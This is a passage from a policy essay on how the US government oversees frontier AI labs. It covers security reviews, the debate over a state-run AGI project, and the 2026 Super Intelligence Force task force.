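The government has already moved towards the third form, directing private labs. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary framework under which the NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews that have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. VandeHei says the administration has rejected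 or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

The government also gets to use the systems that companies build. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. All this gives officials early knowledge of what the labs can do and some power to delay releases, and it takes almost no government computing power. But it depends on the companies' cooperation. A lab that refused could challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did, and officials cannot easily make a company build something it doesn't want to.

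### Arguments for and against a state programme

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The commission was concerned that China might get there first. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that its report offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Chinese labs have since stayed within months of the American leaders, which is stronger evidence of competition but does not show that a state project would win.

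In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would grow frightened and start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He considered it unthinkable that the government would leave a decisive military technology to a start-up. The NSA's reaction suggests he was right that officials would become frightened. By early December 2026, though, the government had responded with reviews and requests but had not begun its own project.

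Maxwell Tabarrok disputed the prediction in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, pointing out that electricity, aerospace and the internet also mattered to the military and remained largely private. A commenter replied that AI is closer to nuclear weapons, because governments could watch and control the difficult step of enriching uranium and might be able to do the same with large training clusters. The comparison works for the largest clusters, but less well for what other developers can do cheaply a few months later.

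Security is probably the strongest argument for state control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, contends that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all American frontier labs. If so, the United States is paying to develop technology its main rival can copy. A state project could screen staff and isolate its networks.

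A government project might still leak, as Los Alamos did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The government can also tighten security at private labs without taking them over, which would be much quicker than building a new laboratory, provided the labs accept the inconvenience. A presidential memo of June 2026 told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

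Supporters of public control say that elected officials should make decisions with such large consequences. The public could own AI companies without the government running them. R&D World reported in June that President Trump wanted to "look into" having AI companies give the American public an ownership stake. A minority stake would give the public a share of the profits but little say over what the labs train.

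In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar draw the opposite conclusion about power. They warn that if one project controlled the most capable AI, a few people at the top could use it to seize power, because they would no longer need large numbers of soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. Competing labs are a safeguard against that. Supporters of a state project could answer that courts and Congress can oversee an agency more closely than a private company. But the security argument calls for a great deal of secrecy, which would weaken that oversight.

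A state project could also make the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would respond to a Manhattan Project for AI. It could sabotage the data centres, which are too large to hide, or speed up its own programme. Aschenbrenner argues that China will make a formidable effort anyway, so restraint would only give away the lead. The disagreement depends on how a rival would distinguish a state project from the enormous private build-out already under way. If a data centre openly belonged to a government project, its military purpose would be much clearer.

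The last objection is that the state would be slow. Curi reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, are wary of anything that might hold back the companies. In May, Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded the President to scrap an order because its 90-day review window could slow American labs in their competition with China. A takeover would disrupt the labs far more than a review. But Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips could bring larger training runs forward by about a year. A merged project would have more computing power, but might waste much of it while rival teams settled who was in charge.

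### What the Super Intelligence Force does

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a policy group, not a programme to build advanced AI, and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle the technology. It will consult groups ranging from AI companies and infrastructure operators to religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

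The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days should end in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the President's science advisers to study risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and how to control models and hold developers accountable. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told labs to report incidents.

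None of these tasks involves buying chips, hiring model developers or training models. The group is also unlikely to propose heavy regulation. Scott Kupor, its co-chair, told Curi that fixed rules could soon be obsolete, and he expects outside audits and reports to company boards to provide much of the oversight. He also suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of the field. The task force could still recommend a government programme in February, but Congress would have to fund it, and the President has told the group not to hold up innovation.
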